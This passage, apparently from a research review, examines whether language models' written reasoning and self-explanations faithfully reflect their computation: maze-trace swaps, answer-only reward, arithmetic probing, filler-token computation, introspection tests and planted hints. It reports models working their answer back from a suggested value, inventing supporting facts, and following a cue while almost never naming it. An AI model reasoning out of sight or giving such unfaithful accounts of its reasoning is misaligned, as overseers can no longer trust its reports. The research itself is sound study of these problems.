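| Corridors | Long corridors | 0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Corridors | Caves | 0.1% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Scattered walls | Scattered walls | – | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Scattered walls | Caves | – | 62.1% | 95.4% |

The swapped traces gave better results in nine of the ten comparisons, which covered five kinds of test maze for each training set. The advantage on mazes with scattered walls persisted when the researchers retrained the models from a different random start (86.8 against 64.9 percent) and when they shuffled the traces differently.

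In a smaller experiment, accuracy fell to about 60 percent when the researchers swapped three quarters of the traces, but recovered when they swapped all of them. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a consistent pattern in the training data matters more than its meaning.

Irrelevant text could help because each extra token gives the network another forward pass. Later passes can draw on the activity of earlier ones, so the network could work on the maze it was given while writing about a different one. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a related finding by New York University researchers, that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought. Nobody has shown that the maze models compute this way.

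The swap shows that a model can learn to solve mazes without a meaningful trace, but not that the models trained on correct traces ignored theirs, because these are different networks. Those models' lower scores could even be a sign that they used their traces. If a model reads its path off its trace, a mistake in the search will make the path wrong. A model trained on swapped traces gains nothing by relying on them, so mistakes in its trace do no harm.

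### Rewarding only the path

Companies usually train reasoning models further with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers regardless of the steps. Valmeekam and colleagues did the same with their maze models, using 10,000 new mazes. The scattered-wall model's accuracy on scattered-wall mazes rose from 56.2 to 89.1 percent, while the share of its correct paths that came with valid steps fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent.

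| Share of all test mazes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct path, valid trace | 46% | 39% |
| Correct path, invalid trace | 11% | 50% |
| Wrong path | 44% | 11% |

The whole improvement thus came from correct paths with invalid traces. Such training does not always have this effect, since the corridor model improved from 79.9 to 89.6 percent on familiar mazes while the validity of its traces stayed at around 98 percent. The reward did not encourage either model to follow the algorithm's rules.

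Across all five kinds of maze, the share of the scattered-wall model's traces whose first error was closing a square not on the open list rose from 18 to 40 percent. Some of these traces might still be useful. For example, if the model learned to leave out "create" lines it didn't need, the verifier would reject the trace, but the remaining lines could lead to the goal. The published error counts don't distinguish such shortcuts from meaningless steps.

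### Length as a sign of effort

The length of A*'s own trace is a natural measure of a maze's difficulty, so it can be used to test the common assumption that a long chain of thought is a sign that a model is working hard on a difficult problem. On familiar corridor mazes, the length of the corridor model's traces followed this measure closely, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (a value of 1 means that a harder maze always gets a longer trace). On mazes with scattered walls, the correlation was 0.02.

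The corridor model solved none of the scattered-wall mazes, so the second figure measures only the length of failed searches. A companion paper, *Performative Thinking?* (2025), tested the model on 100 grids where the start and goal were in open space. The model solved only five of these trivial problems and often kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. Length can therefore reflect unfamiliarity instead of difficulty, at least in a model that has seen only corridors.

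### The check on a pretrained model

Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model, on 50,000 corridor mazes with the search written out in English. They describe the results as largely consistent with those of the small models, but the table only partly supports this.

| Test mazes | Path only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
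| Long corridors | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
| Caves | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |
| Scattered walls | 0.2% | 6.0% | 0.7% |

The model trained on swapped traces did far better than the original model, which solved 1.3 percent of the corridor mazes. But training on paths alone worked about as well or better, so the swapped traces added nothing. Correct traces helped considerably on long corridors, where every correct path came after a valid trace. Valmeekam and colleagues note that Qwen3-8B may already have been trained on mazes, in which case it needed to learn little more than the right answer format.

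### Why a valid trace need not be faithful

A trace can pass the verifier and still be unfaithful, because the model may have found the path within a few forward passes and not used what it wrote. An invalid trace can still have led the model to the path if its only error was harmless, such as closing a square twice.

Some of the mismatches in the maze study are evidence about faithfulness. In 8 percent of the corridor model's answers, the trace obeyed the search rules, but the model gave a different path from the one the trace led to. The model therefore did not produce those paths by carrying out the written search as A* prescribes.

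*The Kinetics of Reasoning* (Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger gap in small transformers trained to write intermediate steps. One task was to find the only item that met two conditions. For items not used in the training problems, the written steps were 93 percent accurate, but the final answer was right only 1 percent of the time. On other tasks, the models gave correct answers early in training while skipping or contradicting their steps. Later in training, their steps and answers agreed.

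The opposite case, in which an invalid trace still drives the answer, probably occurs in the school maths problems studied in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026). Each problem describes quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of manatees in each salt marsh and the number of organs in each manatee. A program checks whether every step uses the right quantities and correct arithmetic. The researchers trained small models only on valid traces for problems with up to 15 operations. On problems with 23 operations, 750 of the correct answers (31.6 percent) had invalid traces.

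In 377 of those 750 traces, a step used the wrong quantities. In 234 of these, the mistake left the value unchanged. For example, a model might use the number of salivary glands where it needed the number of manatees, when both were 21. In another 119, a later multiplication by zero removed the error. The written arithmetic in these traces still leads to the right answer, so they may accurately record how the model got there, even though they are bad derivations.

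*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) offers an analogy for traces that matter without explaining anything. A person is solving a problem on a whiteboard, but their memory is wiped every ten seconds and they can add only one word before each reset. The words have to preserve their progress, but needn't record the calculations they did in their head, and could be written in a private code.

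Their numerical example is the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, in which a program can compute each number from the earlier ones. The list has everything the program needs to continue, but it doesn't show how to get from 14 to 42. A program could also add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. It would then write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and work just as well, but a reader who took the numbers literally would be wrong about all of them. These examples show that useful text can mislead readers, but not that trained models use such codes.

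### The case against calling the steps thoughts

Many of the same researchers built a broader argument on the maze results in a position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026). They accept that writing tokens before an answer improves accuracy, but object to inferring from this that the tokens show users how the model reached its answer. A model may write "aha" or "wait a minute" only because people write such phrases.

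They suggest that the tokens work as additions to the prompt. For a given task, some extra text makes a correct solution more likely, and training teaches the model to produce such text itself. The text doesn't have to make sense to people for this to work. Kambhampati compares the process in Quanta Magazine to mumbling words to jog your memory.

Kambhampati and colleagues worry that traces lead people to trust answers they shouldn't. In one of the group's studies, people who couldn't check an answer themselves were more likely to accept a wrong one if they also saw the model's reasoning or a summary of it. The researchers therefore recommend checking the solution itself and giving no weight to how convincing the steps sound. They leave open whether a trace can be meaningful, but argue that any meaning may be accidental and that users can't rely on it.

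The maze evidence supports this caution more than the stronger idea that the content of traces is irrelevant. Jacovi and Goldberg proposed grading faithfulness by model and type of input. By that standard, the traces are a useful guide on familiar mazes, where they are valid for 97.7 percent of correct paths, but a poor one on the hardest mazes, where they are valid for about half of correct paths. Faithfulness still requires more than agreement with the rules.

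Puduppully and colleagues, whose team includes Kambhampati and Palod, found a clearer limit when they repeated the swap in school maths:

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 58.0% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 17.4% |
| Correct, with the beginning scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 60.1% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 17.7% |

A model that always answered 0 would score about 15 percent, so the models with swapped traces had learned almost nothing that worked on long problems. They also did slightly worse than models that wrote no trace. Whether the trace was relevant made a large difference here, unlike in the mazes.

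Puduppully and colleagues suggest that this is because longer maths problems require more calculations in sequence, each using the result of the one before. A single forward pass can do only a limited number of these, so the model has to write results down. The new kinds of maze had different layouts but the same grid size, and may not have required more steps in sequence.

In the version of the scrambled traces shown in the table, the researchers randomly reordered the tokens of the opening sentences, which make up about a fifth of the trace on average, and left the rest intact. Models trained on these traces learned to write the scrambled opening too, so none of their traces was valid, but the models were as accurate as those trained on correct traces. A trace can evidently fail a check of the whole and still contain useful calculations. Puduppully and colleagues state that their experiments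 don't measure whether the trace is a faithful record of the computation.

### Testing whether the answer depends on the trace

Other researchers have tested this dependence directly in models that reason in ordinary language. *Thought Anchors* (2025) restarts a model's reasoning many times from the beginning of each sentence and measures how the sentence affects the final answer. It finds that some sentences guide much of the reasoning that follows. Kambhampati and colleagues exempt this kind of work from their criticism because it studies how the tokens help the model, not what a user can learn from them.

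*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) instead cuts the reasoning short at different points, and finds a point after which the remaining steps have little effect on the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts hints into the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models to see whether their answers change. It finds that the reasoning does influence the output, but the models don't acknowledge this. Together, these studies suggest that some of the written steps contribute to the answer, but not all of them.

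A trace that influences the model's output isn't necessarily faithful either. In Levy and colleagues' coded sequence, changing 24 to 25 would change the next number, even though neither number means what it appears to mean. A better test is whether the answer changes in the way the text implies.

The maze models would suit such a test well. In a maze with loops, two equally short routes may lead to the same square. Researchers could edit a trace so that the search reaches the square by the other route, leaving the trace valid and the path just as short. If the model then wrote the other path, it would be following the trace as A* prescribes, since the maze gives no reason to prefer either route. Valmeekam and colleagues did not try this. The result would need careful interpretation, because editing the steps can itself change how a model reaches its answer, as Kang, Musker and colleagues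 (2026) found for written addition in *Schrödinger's CoT*.

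## Written arithmetic steps and when the answer is computed

Most of the maze models were trained only on mazes, and some could solve them while writing traces swapped in from other mazes. Pretrained language models also write out steps for problems they might be able to solve without writing any. In arithmetic, researchers know every intermediate value and can look for the point where each one first appears inside the network. The timing is evidence of whether the model computes the answer as it writes or already has one, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it wrote a cosine value to fit the answer the user had suggested.

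### Following one problem through the chain

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, looked for these values in nine open models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. A typical problem gives A = 4 + B and B = 1 + 2 and asks for A. Three solved examples in the prompt showed the models how to set out their steps:

1. A = 4 + B
2. B = 1 + 2
3. B = 3
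4. A = 4 + B
5. A = 4 + 3
6. A = 7

The researchers trained a separate probe for each value at every token and layer, using 10,000 problems, and tested the probes on 2,000 others. No sum appeared in both sets, so a probe could not succeed by memorising sums such as 1 + 2 = 3.

In all nine models, the probes first exceeded 90 percent accuracy at step 3 for B and at step 6 for A. Before the chain began, the best probes identified B in 29 to 67 percent of problems and A in 18 to 26 percent. In five of the models, the figure for A was 17.8 percent, which is probably what a probe scores by always naming the most common answer.

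The table gives the best probe accuracy for Qwen2.5 7B on three types of problem. Each one asks for A.

| Problem | Value | Operations needed | Before the chain | During the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 4 + B, B = 3 | B | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| | A | 1 | 35.8% | 100% |
| A = 4 + B, B = 1 + 2, C = 3 + 5 | B | 1 | 47.7% | 100% |
| | A | 2 | 17.2% | 100% |
| | C | 1 | 43.7% | 23.7% |
| A = 4 + B, B = 1 + C, C = 1 + 1 | C | 1 | 50.6% | 100% |
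| | B | 2 | 22.6% | 100% |
| | A | 3 | 18.1% | 100% |

There are two exceptions to the pattern. In the first problem, the model can read B directly, so the probes find it at once. In the second, C has no bearing on A, and the probes never find C reliably, apparently because the model doesn't work out values it doesn't need.

A probe that finds a 3 just before the model writes "3" is only reading the next token, so the low accuracy before the chain begins is more informative. That low accuracy doesn't prove that the values are absent, because the probes were linear. Linear probes also missed the board state in Othello-GPT until researchers changed what the probes were trained to predict.

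Patching gives firmer evidence. Kudo and colleagues took activity from one problem and inserted it into another with a different value of B. In Qwen2.5 7B, the value the model wrote in step 3 changed when they inserted the activity at the copy of B's equation in step 2, but barely changed when they inserted it at the original equation in the question. The 3 in step 5 depended on step 3 and not on step 2, so the model was looking up the value it had written rather than adding 1 and 2 again. In models from other families, the question also had a weak influence on step 3.

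The results for the final answer are harder to interpret. Kudo and colleagues counted a patch as successful only if the model gave the other problem's answer. But if they changed B alone, a model that used the new value would add it to the original problem's other number and usually get an answer that matches neither problem.

Kudo and colleagues conclude that the chains faithfully reflect the computation, at least on these problems. However, the examples prescribed the steps, so the models did not produce this description of their method on their own. Qwen2.5 7B got 77.8 percent of the two-operation problems right when it had to give the answer immediately. It could therefore often find the answer without the chain, but there is little sign that it did so when it was going to write the steps.

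### When the hidden value is right and the written one is wrong

Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest of the nine models, made more mistakes than the others. When it wrote a wrong value for B, the probes had often found the correct value a few tokens earlier. In one case they found 4, but the model wrote 0.

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, studied addition mistakes in Gemma 2 2B. They had the model add pairs of three-digit numbers and selected a set of sums, half of which it got wrong. They used the model's internal activity at the equals sign to train two probes, one to predict the first digit the model would write and the other to predict the correct first digit. Both were right more than 90 percent of the time in the last layers. By comparing the two predictions, they could usually tell in advance whether the model would make a mistake.

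A probe could in principle learn to add the two numbers itself. Sun and colleagues checked for this at layer 5, where probes could already read nearly all the digits of both numbers. Probes for the correct answer did poorly until much later layers, so they evidently relied on computation the model did in between. The researchers suggest that the model's internal activity contains partial, noisy information about the right answer, which the model doesn't fully use.

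Probes trained on these bare sums also detected wrong steps in written solutions to word problems, with more than 80 percent accuracy. A wrong step can therefore leave out something the model had partly worked out. If later steps use the written value, the chain of steps is still an accurate record of how the mistake reached the answer.

### Answers that probes can read before the reasoning

Outside arithmetic, probes often detect the answer much earlier. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. They trained probes on the last token before the chain of thought to predict the model's eventual answer. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe rates a question the model will answer "yes" above one it will answer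 "no", where guessing scores 0.5.

These are averages over the five models:

| Task | Gain in accuracy from writing steps | AUC before the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Is this behaviour socially acceptable? | −0.2 points | 0.996 |
| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | 1.2 points | 0.996 |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 9.4 points | 0.910 |
| Does this conclusion follow from the premises? | 9.7 points | 0.748 |

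The probes had the most trouble predicting the answer on logical deduction, where the written steps helped most. Cox and colleagues infer that the models compute those answers while writing the steps, which agrees with the results for arithmetic. But the steps helped almost as much on sports questions, where the probes did far better. The probes probably did better there because a sports question depends on one or two facts, while a deduction requires steps that build on each other.

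A probe may predict an answer before the model has settled on it. For example, the probe might detect that a sentence seems implausible, and the model might then reason its way to the same conclusion. Cox and colleagues therefore pushed the model's activity along the probe's direction while it wrote. This changed the answers more often than pushing equally hard in a random direction. In some of the resulting chains of thought, the model invented a fact to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. In others, it gave true premises and then a conclusion that didn't follow.

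However, the push continued while the model wrote its answer, so it may have acted partly on the answer directly and not on an earlier decision. In one reasoning model, the push rarely changed the answer.

Changing the text of the chain of thought also gave mixed results. When Cox and colleagues replaced the chain with an ellipsis, at most 20 percent of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they inserted a misleading chain about an anachronism, every model changed more than half of its answers. The models could answer these questions without a chain, but often followed a wrong one when it was present.

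### Dependence along a longer chain

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, asked whether later steps matter less than earlier ones. They tested three models on 100 problems of each of three kinds: matching nested brackets (known as Dyck strings), deductions about invented categories, and school maths. In each chain they corrupted one step, for example by changing 15 × 2 = 30 to 15 × 2 = 32, and deleted everything after it. They then measured the correct answer's lead over its strongest rival in the model's output scores:

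drop = 100 × (lead with the full chain − lead with the corrupted chain) / |lead with the full chain|

If the right answer's lead falls from 10 to 4, the drop is 60%. A drop above 100% means a wrong answer has overtaken the right one, and a negative drop means the corruption increased the right answer's lead.

| Model | Average drop, deductions | Step with the largest drop | Average drop, school maths | Step with the largest drop |
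|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.6 | 16 of 16 | 96.7 | 6 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 84.3 | 16 of 16 | 96.1 | 5 of 8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −52.5 | 11 of 16 | 61.5 | 6 of 8 |

All three models depended heavily on their written steps in school maths, but the average drops on the bracket problems were small, at most about 13. Gemma failed every bracket problem, although a probe could read the current nesting depth from its activity with 82 percent accuracy.

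Ye and colleagues report a "reasoning horizon" 70 to 85 percent of the way through the chain, after which further steps contribute little or do harm. Their own figures support this only loosely, since just three of the nine combinations of model and task have their largest drop in that range. Two models showed no decay in deductions, where the last step mattered most.

The design also makes the position of the largest drop hard to interpret. Because the researchers deleted all the later steps, a large drop may come from the missing steps rather than the error. The researchers acknowledge that a small drop may mean the earlier steps were already enough.

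Ye and colleagues take Gemma's negative score on deductions as a sign that Gemma has already computed the answer and that the chain distracts it. But they corrupted deductions with changes such as turning "every" into "no", and each answer was "true" or "false". A "no" in the chain could make "false" more likely whether or not Gemma had computed the answer beforehand. Prompting Gemma to answer without a chain would be a more direct test.

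### Edits that change the mechanism

These tests all assume that a model treats an altered step the way it would have treated the original. Kang and colleagues, at Brown University, found that this assumption can fail. They had the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B add two three-digit numbers in a fixed format. For 325 + 241, it would write 325 + 200 = 525, then 525 + 40 = 565, then 565 + 1 = 566. If the second step is altered to begin with 625 instead of 525, a model that uses the written number should continue with 665, and one that ignores it should write 565.

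The model followed the edit 39.3 percent of the time, averaged over five points in the chain. Even when it only had to copy the finished sum, it copied the edited number about half the time and otherwise wrote the original. These results suggest that much of the chain does not affect the answer.

But the edited chain contradicts itself, giving first 525 and then 625, so a careful reader would suspect an error. Kang and colleagues let the model continue freely and labelled 60 continuations by hand. The model openly corrected the error in 73 percent of them and carried it through to a wrong answer in only 3 percent. In the rest, it reached the right answer by adding a step that made the error harmless or by ignoring what it had written.

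To see what the edit did inside the network, they recorded the model's attention while it solved other sums without edits. They then imposed this attention on the edited runs. The figures are for the second addition:

| Attention during the edited run | Model follows the edited number |
|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Taken from other edited runs | 14.7% |
| Taken from unedited runs | 73.3% |

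With its ordinary attention, the model mostly used the written number. The edit had shifted the model's attention elsewhere. The control in the second row shows that imposing attention from another sum doesn't by itself make the model follow the edit. The model was most likely to follow the edit when the researchers made it in layers 5 to 19, presumably because that was too late for the model to detect the error but before it had settled on an answer.

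The 73.3 percent figure is probably closer to what happens in an undisturbed chain, but it also comes from an artificial state, since the model can't redirect its attention as it normally would. Kang and colleagues doubt that experiments can in general establish how a model works without interference.

The bias mostly makes a model seem to depend on its written steps less than it really does, because the model gives less weight to a step that has been edited. It therefore casts more doubt on studies that find little dependence than on the finding that Qwen2.5 7B uses the values it has written.

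### What a model can do without the steps

As with the swapped maze traces, a chain could help merely by giving the network more forward passes. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, replaced the steps with rows of dots and showed that this can happen. In their task, 3SUM, the model must decide whether any three entries in a list add up to zero in every digit, counting only the last digit of each total. In the list 14, 52, 37, 44, the entries 14, 52 and 44 qualify, because 1 + 5 + 4 and 4 + 2 + 4 both make 10. On lists of twelve three-digit entries, a small transformer with 34 million parameters was right 66 percent of the time when it answered at once, which is close to guessing, and every time when dots came before the answer.

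Pfau and colleagues describe how a network could do this while the text shows only dots. At each dot, the network adds one pair of entries, and in the next layer it searches for a third entry that completes the sum. At the answer token, it checks whether the search succeeded at any of the dots.

The model learned to use the dots only when half of its training examples had the sums of the pairs written out. With dots alone, accuracy stayed at about 71 percent on slightly longer lists. Training on chains in which later steps depended on earlier ones didn't help either, except possibly in one run out of nine.

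Dots let the network do more calculations in parallel but, unlike written results, they don't let it do more in sequence. Theory therefore predicts that dots won't help with long problems in which each step needs the result of the one before, such as following a series of shuffles or checking whether two squares in a large maze are connected. It doesn't predict how many steps a particular model can do.

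Filler text did not improve the results of Claude 2 or GPT-3.5 in 2023, but current models can do more without written steps. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, solved 45 percent of a set of mostly easy competition problems without written steps, and 51 percent when the prompt also contained the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler. Dots or dummy Latin text worked about as well as the numbers.

Ryan Greenblatt, in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025), converted such results into the time a person would need. Without written steps, Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of solving a problem that takes a person about 3.5 minutes, and this time had been doubling every nine months. At that rate, it would reach nearly nine minutes by the end of 2026. The human times are rough because Opus 4.5 estimated them. The models that Bie and colleagues tested in the same way were weak at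 long sums.

How an auditor should read a model's written steps depends largely on what the model can do without them. If a problem needs more sequential calculations than the model can do in one forward pass, the written tokens must carry some of the results forward. If the model could have answered immediately, it may still have computed the answer through the written steps, as Qwen2.5 7B seems to have done, but the auditor can't assume so. As models improve, more problems will fall into this uncertain group.

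An auditor can estimate how large the group is by having the model answer the same problems with and without written steps. On the two-operation problems, Qwen2.5 7B scored 99.5 percent when it wrote just the two values, such as B = 3 and A = 7, and 77.8 percent when it wrote only the answer. Writing B first therefore turned a wrong answer into a right one on at least a fifth of the problems. The auditor would also have to test filler of the same length to be sure that the value itself helped, and not just the extra forward passes.

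## Whether a self-explanation draws on the computation it describes

When a model writes its steps before its answer, researchers can edit the steps and see whether the answer changes. When a model explains its answer afterward, researchers instead need to find out whether the explanation depends on the computation that produced the answer. An accurate explanation isn't enough to show this, because a model could describe its method correctly by repeating a textbook.

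Some researchers have tested whether a self-explanation draws on the computation it describes by comparing the model with an outside observer. Others change the model's internal activity and check whether the explanation changes with it.

### Strangers' guesses about people

The observer comparison comes from psychology. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson reviewed experiments in which people explained their behaviour and the experimenters knew one of the real causes. In one, shoppers judged articles of clothing laid out in a row and chose the rightmost four times as often as the leftmost. The shoppers cited fabric quality and denied that position had mattered. In another, people who took a placebo they believed caused palpitations tolerated much stronger electric shocks, but only three of twelve connected this with the pill.

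These results show that people can be wrong about their reasons, but not where the stated reasons come from. Nisbett and Wilson investigated this by comparing participants' guesses with those of outside observers. Participants memorised word pairs, some of which made particular answers more likely later. For example, "ocean–moon" made people more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. The participants guessed which words had influenced their answers, and the outsiders guessed which words would. The outsiders' guesses were unrelated to the real effects but closely matched the participants' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on the same common-sense theories about what influences people.

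It matters that both groups did badly, because if both had done well, the participants might have had real self-knowledge that the comparison could not have detected.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 was that it carried the 1, and someone who had to guess the method would probably give the same explanation.

### Models that predict themselves

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour. In a typical question, the model had to predict the second character of the response it would give if asked to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji". If the model would answer "Togo", the correct prediction is "o". The model had to predict without writing any reasoning, and the researchers checked the prediction by asking it to continue the list in a separate conversation.

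They then trained a second model to predict the first, using the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. On new kinds of task, each model predicted itself better than the other model did:

| Model predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

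The advantage appeared in both directions, so it can't come from one model being more capable. More examples didn't remove it, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 percent. But for GPT-3.5, the advantage was only 0.8 percentage points.

In a further experiment, Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed its behaviour, but did not train it to predict its new behaviour. On questions where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 percent. Predictions based on a fixed, memorised self-description would not have changed in this way.

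The advantage did not extend to every kind of behaviour. Llama predicted with 74.5 percent accuracy whether it would give in to pressure, such as the question "Are you sure?", while GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5 percent accuracy. The models also could not predict features of long responses, such as the name of a story's main character. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by self-simulation, working out internally what it would answer and then reading off the requested feature. A model could not work out a long story this way in a single forward pass.

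Self-simulation gives a model an advantage over observers, but it would give an auditor little information about the model's method. A model could simulate its answer to 36 + 59 and correctly predict that the second digit would be 5 without any information about how it had reached 95. The researchers' definition of self-knowledge would also exclude this prediction, because it rules out facts that any competent model can derive, such as "the second digit of 9 × 4 is 6". An observer test on arithmetic therefore has to cover something that varies between competent models, such as their methods or mistakes.

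### A more similar observer

GPT-4o and Llama are very different models. Song and colleagues avoided this problem by including close relatives among their 21 open models. They measured each model's preference between two similar sentences, such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here", in two ways. The direct measure was the difference between the log probabilities that the model gave to the two sentences. For the stated measure, they asked the model which sentence was better English and recorded how strongly it favoured each reply.

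They then correlated each model's stated preferences with its own direct preferences and with the direct preferences of every other model, including closely matched models such as OLMo models that differed only in their random starting weights.

On the 294 sentence pairs where enough models disagreed for the test to be informative, no correlation exceeded 0.25. A model's statements matched its own probabilities significantly better than those of unrelated models, but not significantly better than those of nearly identical or otherwise related models. The researchers got the same result when models chose between two possible next words, even in random sequences of words, which have no correct answer that all models could have learned.

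The models did well on the grammar questions by both measures, so they evidently understood what the researchers were asking. But Song and colleagues did not train them to report on themselves, and they acknowledge that larger commercial models might do better. *Me, Myself, and π* reports that untrained models, including some commercial ones, predict their own behaviour better on average than other models do. A difference this large would arise by chance only about one time in 50. Most of the other models came from different developers, though, so similarity could explain this result too.

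### Training models to describe their internal activity

These experiments tested what models know about their outputs. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) also asked about models' internal activity. They found the correct answers through interpretability experiments and trained models to state them in words. The model that learns to explain is called the explainer, and the fixed model it explains is called the target.

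In the main task, the explainer received a pattern of activity from the target in place of a token and had to say what kind of text produced it, such as the names of cities. The researchers scored each description by how well another model could use it to predict when the pattern would be active. A score of 100 is a perfect correlation. These are the scores for explaining Llama 3.1 8B:

| Explainer | Single features | Whole activity at one layer |
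|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with activity aligned first | 45.2 | 33.8 |

Llama 3.1 8B explained itself better than Qwen or a Llama model nearly nine times its size explained it. It also needed fewer examples to learn. With 0.8 percent of the training features, it reached 71 percent of its final quality on one measure, while Qwen reached 35 percent.

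But the older Llama 3 8B did just as well, and by Song and colleagues' standard, a tie with a closely related model is not evidence of special self-knowledge. The last two rows suggest that much of the advantage comes from sharing an internal format. An explainer with a different format needs an extra layer to translate the target's activity. When Li and colleagues fitted this layer in advance, the 70B model's score on whole activity nearly tripled, and its score on single features matched the target's own.

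The second task was to predict the result of patching. For example, researchers might give the target "Paris is the capital of" and replace some of its activity with activity from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to say whether the target's next word would change, and to what.

| Target | Explained by itself | Explained by itself, without seeing the inserted activity | Explained by the other model |
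|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 59.9% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6% | 45.2% | 41.7% |

Each model explained itself better than the other model explained it, even when only the other model could see the inserted activity. Most of the advantage must come from something other than reading that activity. Half of the patches left the next word unchanged. In those cases, the right reply included the target's ordinary answer, which a model may know through the kind of self-prediction that Binder and colleagues studied.

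In the third task, a multiple-choice question came with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the explainer had to predict what the target would answer without the hint. Qwen predicted its own answers correctly 62.7 percent of the time and Llama's 33.1 percent. Llama predicted its own answers correctly 18.2 percent of the time and Qwen's 14.6 percent. Li and colleagues take this as a form of self-knowledge, since each explainer predicted itself better than it predicted the other model. But for an auditor who wants to know how hints affect Llama, the relevant comparison is between the two models' predictions about Llama, and Qwen's were correct much more often than Llama's own.

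### What a self-advantage would prove

*Can LLMs Introspect?* proposes two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The first is privileged access: a report must depend on internal states that nobody could work out from the input alone. The second is that the report must come from a second-order representation, an internal state that represents something about another internal state. The paper uses a hypothetical rule to show that the first condition can hold without the second. The rule prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain internal quantity is too large, and it could be reliable without any part of the system representing its own states as such.

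Self-simulation meets the first condition but not the second, because the model only runs its ordinary computation and reads a feature off the result. The paper also argues that a model's advantage in explaining its own activity comes from the architecture, since another model has to translate that activity first. The scores for Llama 3.1 70B support this argument.

The paper's own experiments examine other claims of introspection. In one earlier study, models read short descriptions of people's behaviour, each with a label that researchers had computed from the model's internal activity. The models learned to predict the labels of new descriptions, which seemed to show that they could access that activity. But simple classifiers given only the input words did equally well. When the new experiments used labels that no longer matched the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost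 to the level of always giving the more common label.

A model can correctly report that 27 + 5 involves a carry without drawing on how it computed the sum, since anyone can work out the carry from the numbers.

In another experiment, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B could often report when researchers injected a concept into their activity. However, they also reported an injection when researchers left their activity alone and only told them in the prompt that they were obsessed with some topic. They could not reliably distinguish the two even when given a separate option for manipulation through the prompt. Their reports may therefore reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual.

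Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, kept the text identical across trials so that it gave no clues. They injected a concept at one of ten positions, or at none, and asked the model which position they had changed. Three models named the right position in 44 to 66 percent of trials with an injection, while guessing among the positions would be right in 10 percent. They then found one or two attention heads in each model that helped select the position. When they redirected these heads' attention to a different position, the models tended to report that position instead.

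This is direct evidence that a model's report can depend on its internal activity. But the researchers planted the signal, and noticing a planted signal is different from knowing how one added two numbers. Zou and colleagues count detecting an anomaly as a form of introspection, rather than an alternative to it, if the report depends on the internal change in the right way.

An auditor can ignore much of this dispute, because a report is useful if it changes whenever the model's method changes, even if a mechanism as simple as the imaginary rule produces it. An audit therefore needs the first condition. The second matters more for claims about self-awareness.

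### A planted cue

The most direct way to test whether an explanation draws on the computation it describes is to intervene on the process that produces the explanation. Eftekharizadeh did this in his experiment with misleading hints. He added the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)" to each of the 2,116 questions, where X was always a wrong option. He measured how much more often the models chose X with the sentence than without it, and then asked them why they had chosen it.

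| Model | Increase in choosing the named option | Explanations that named the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% |

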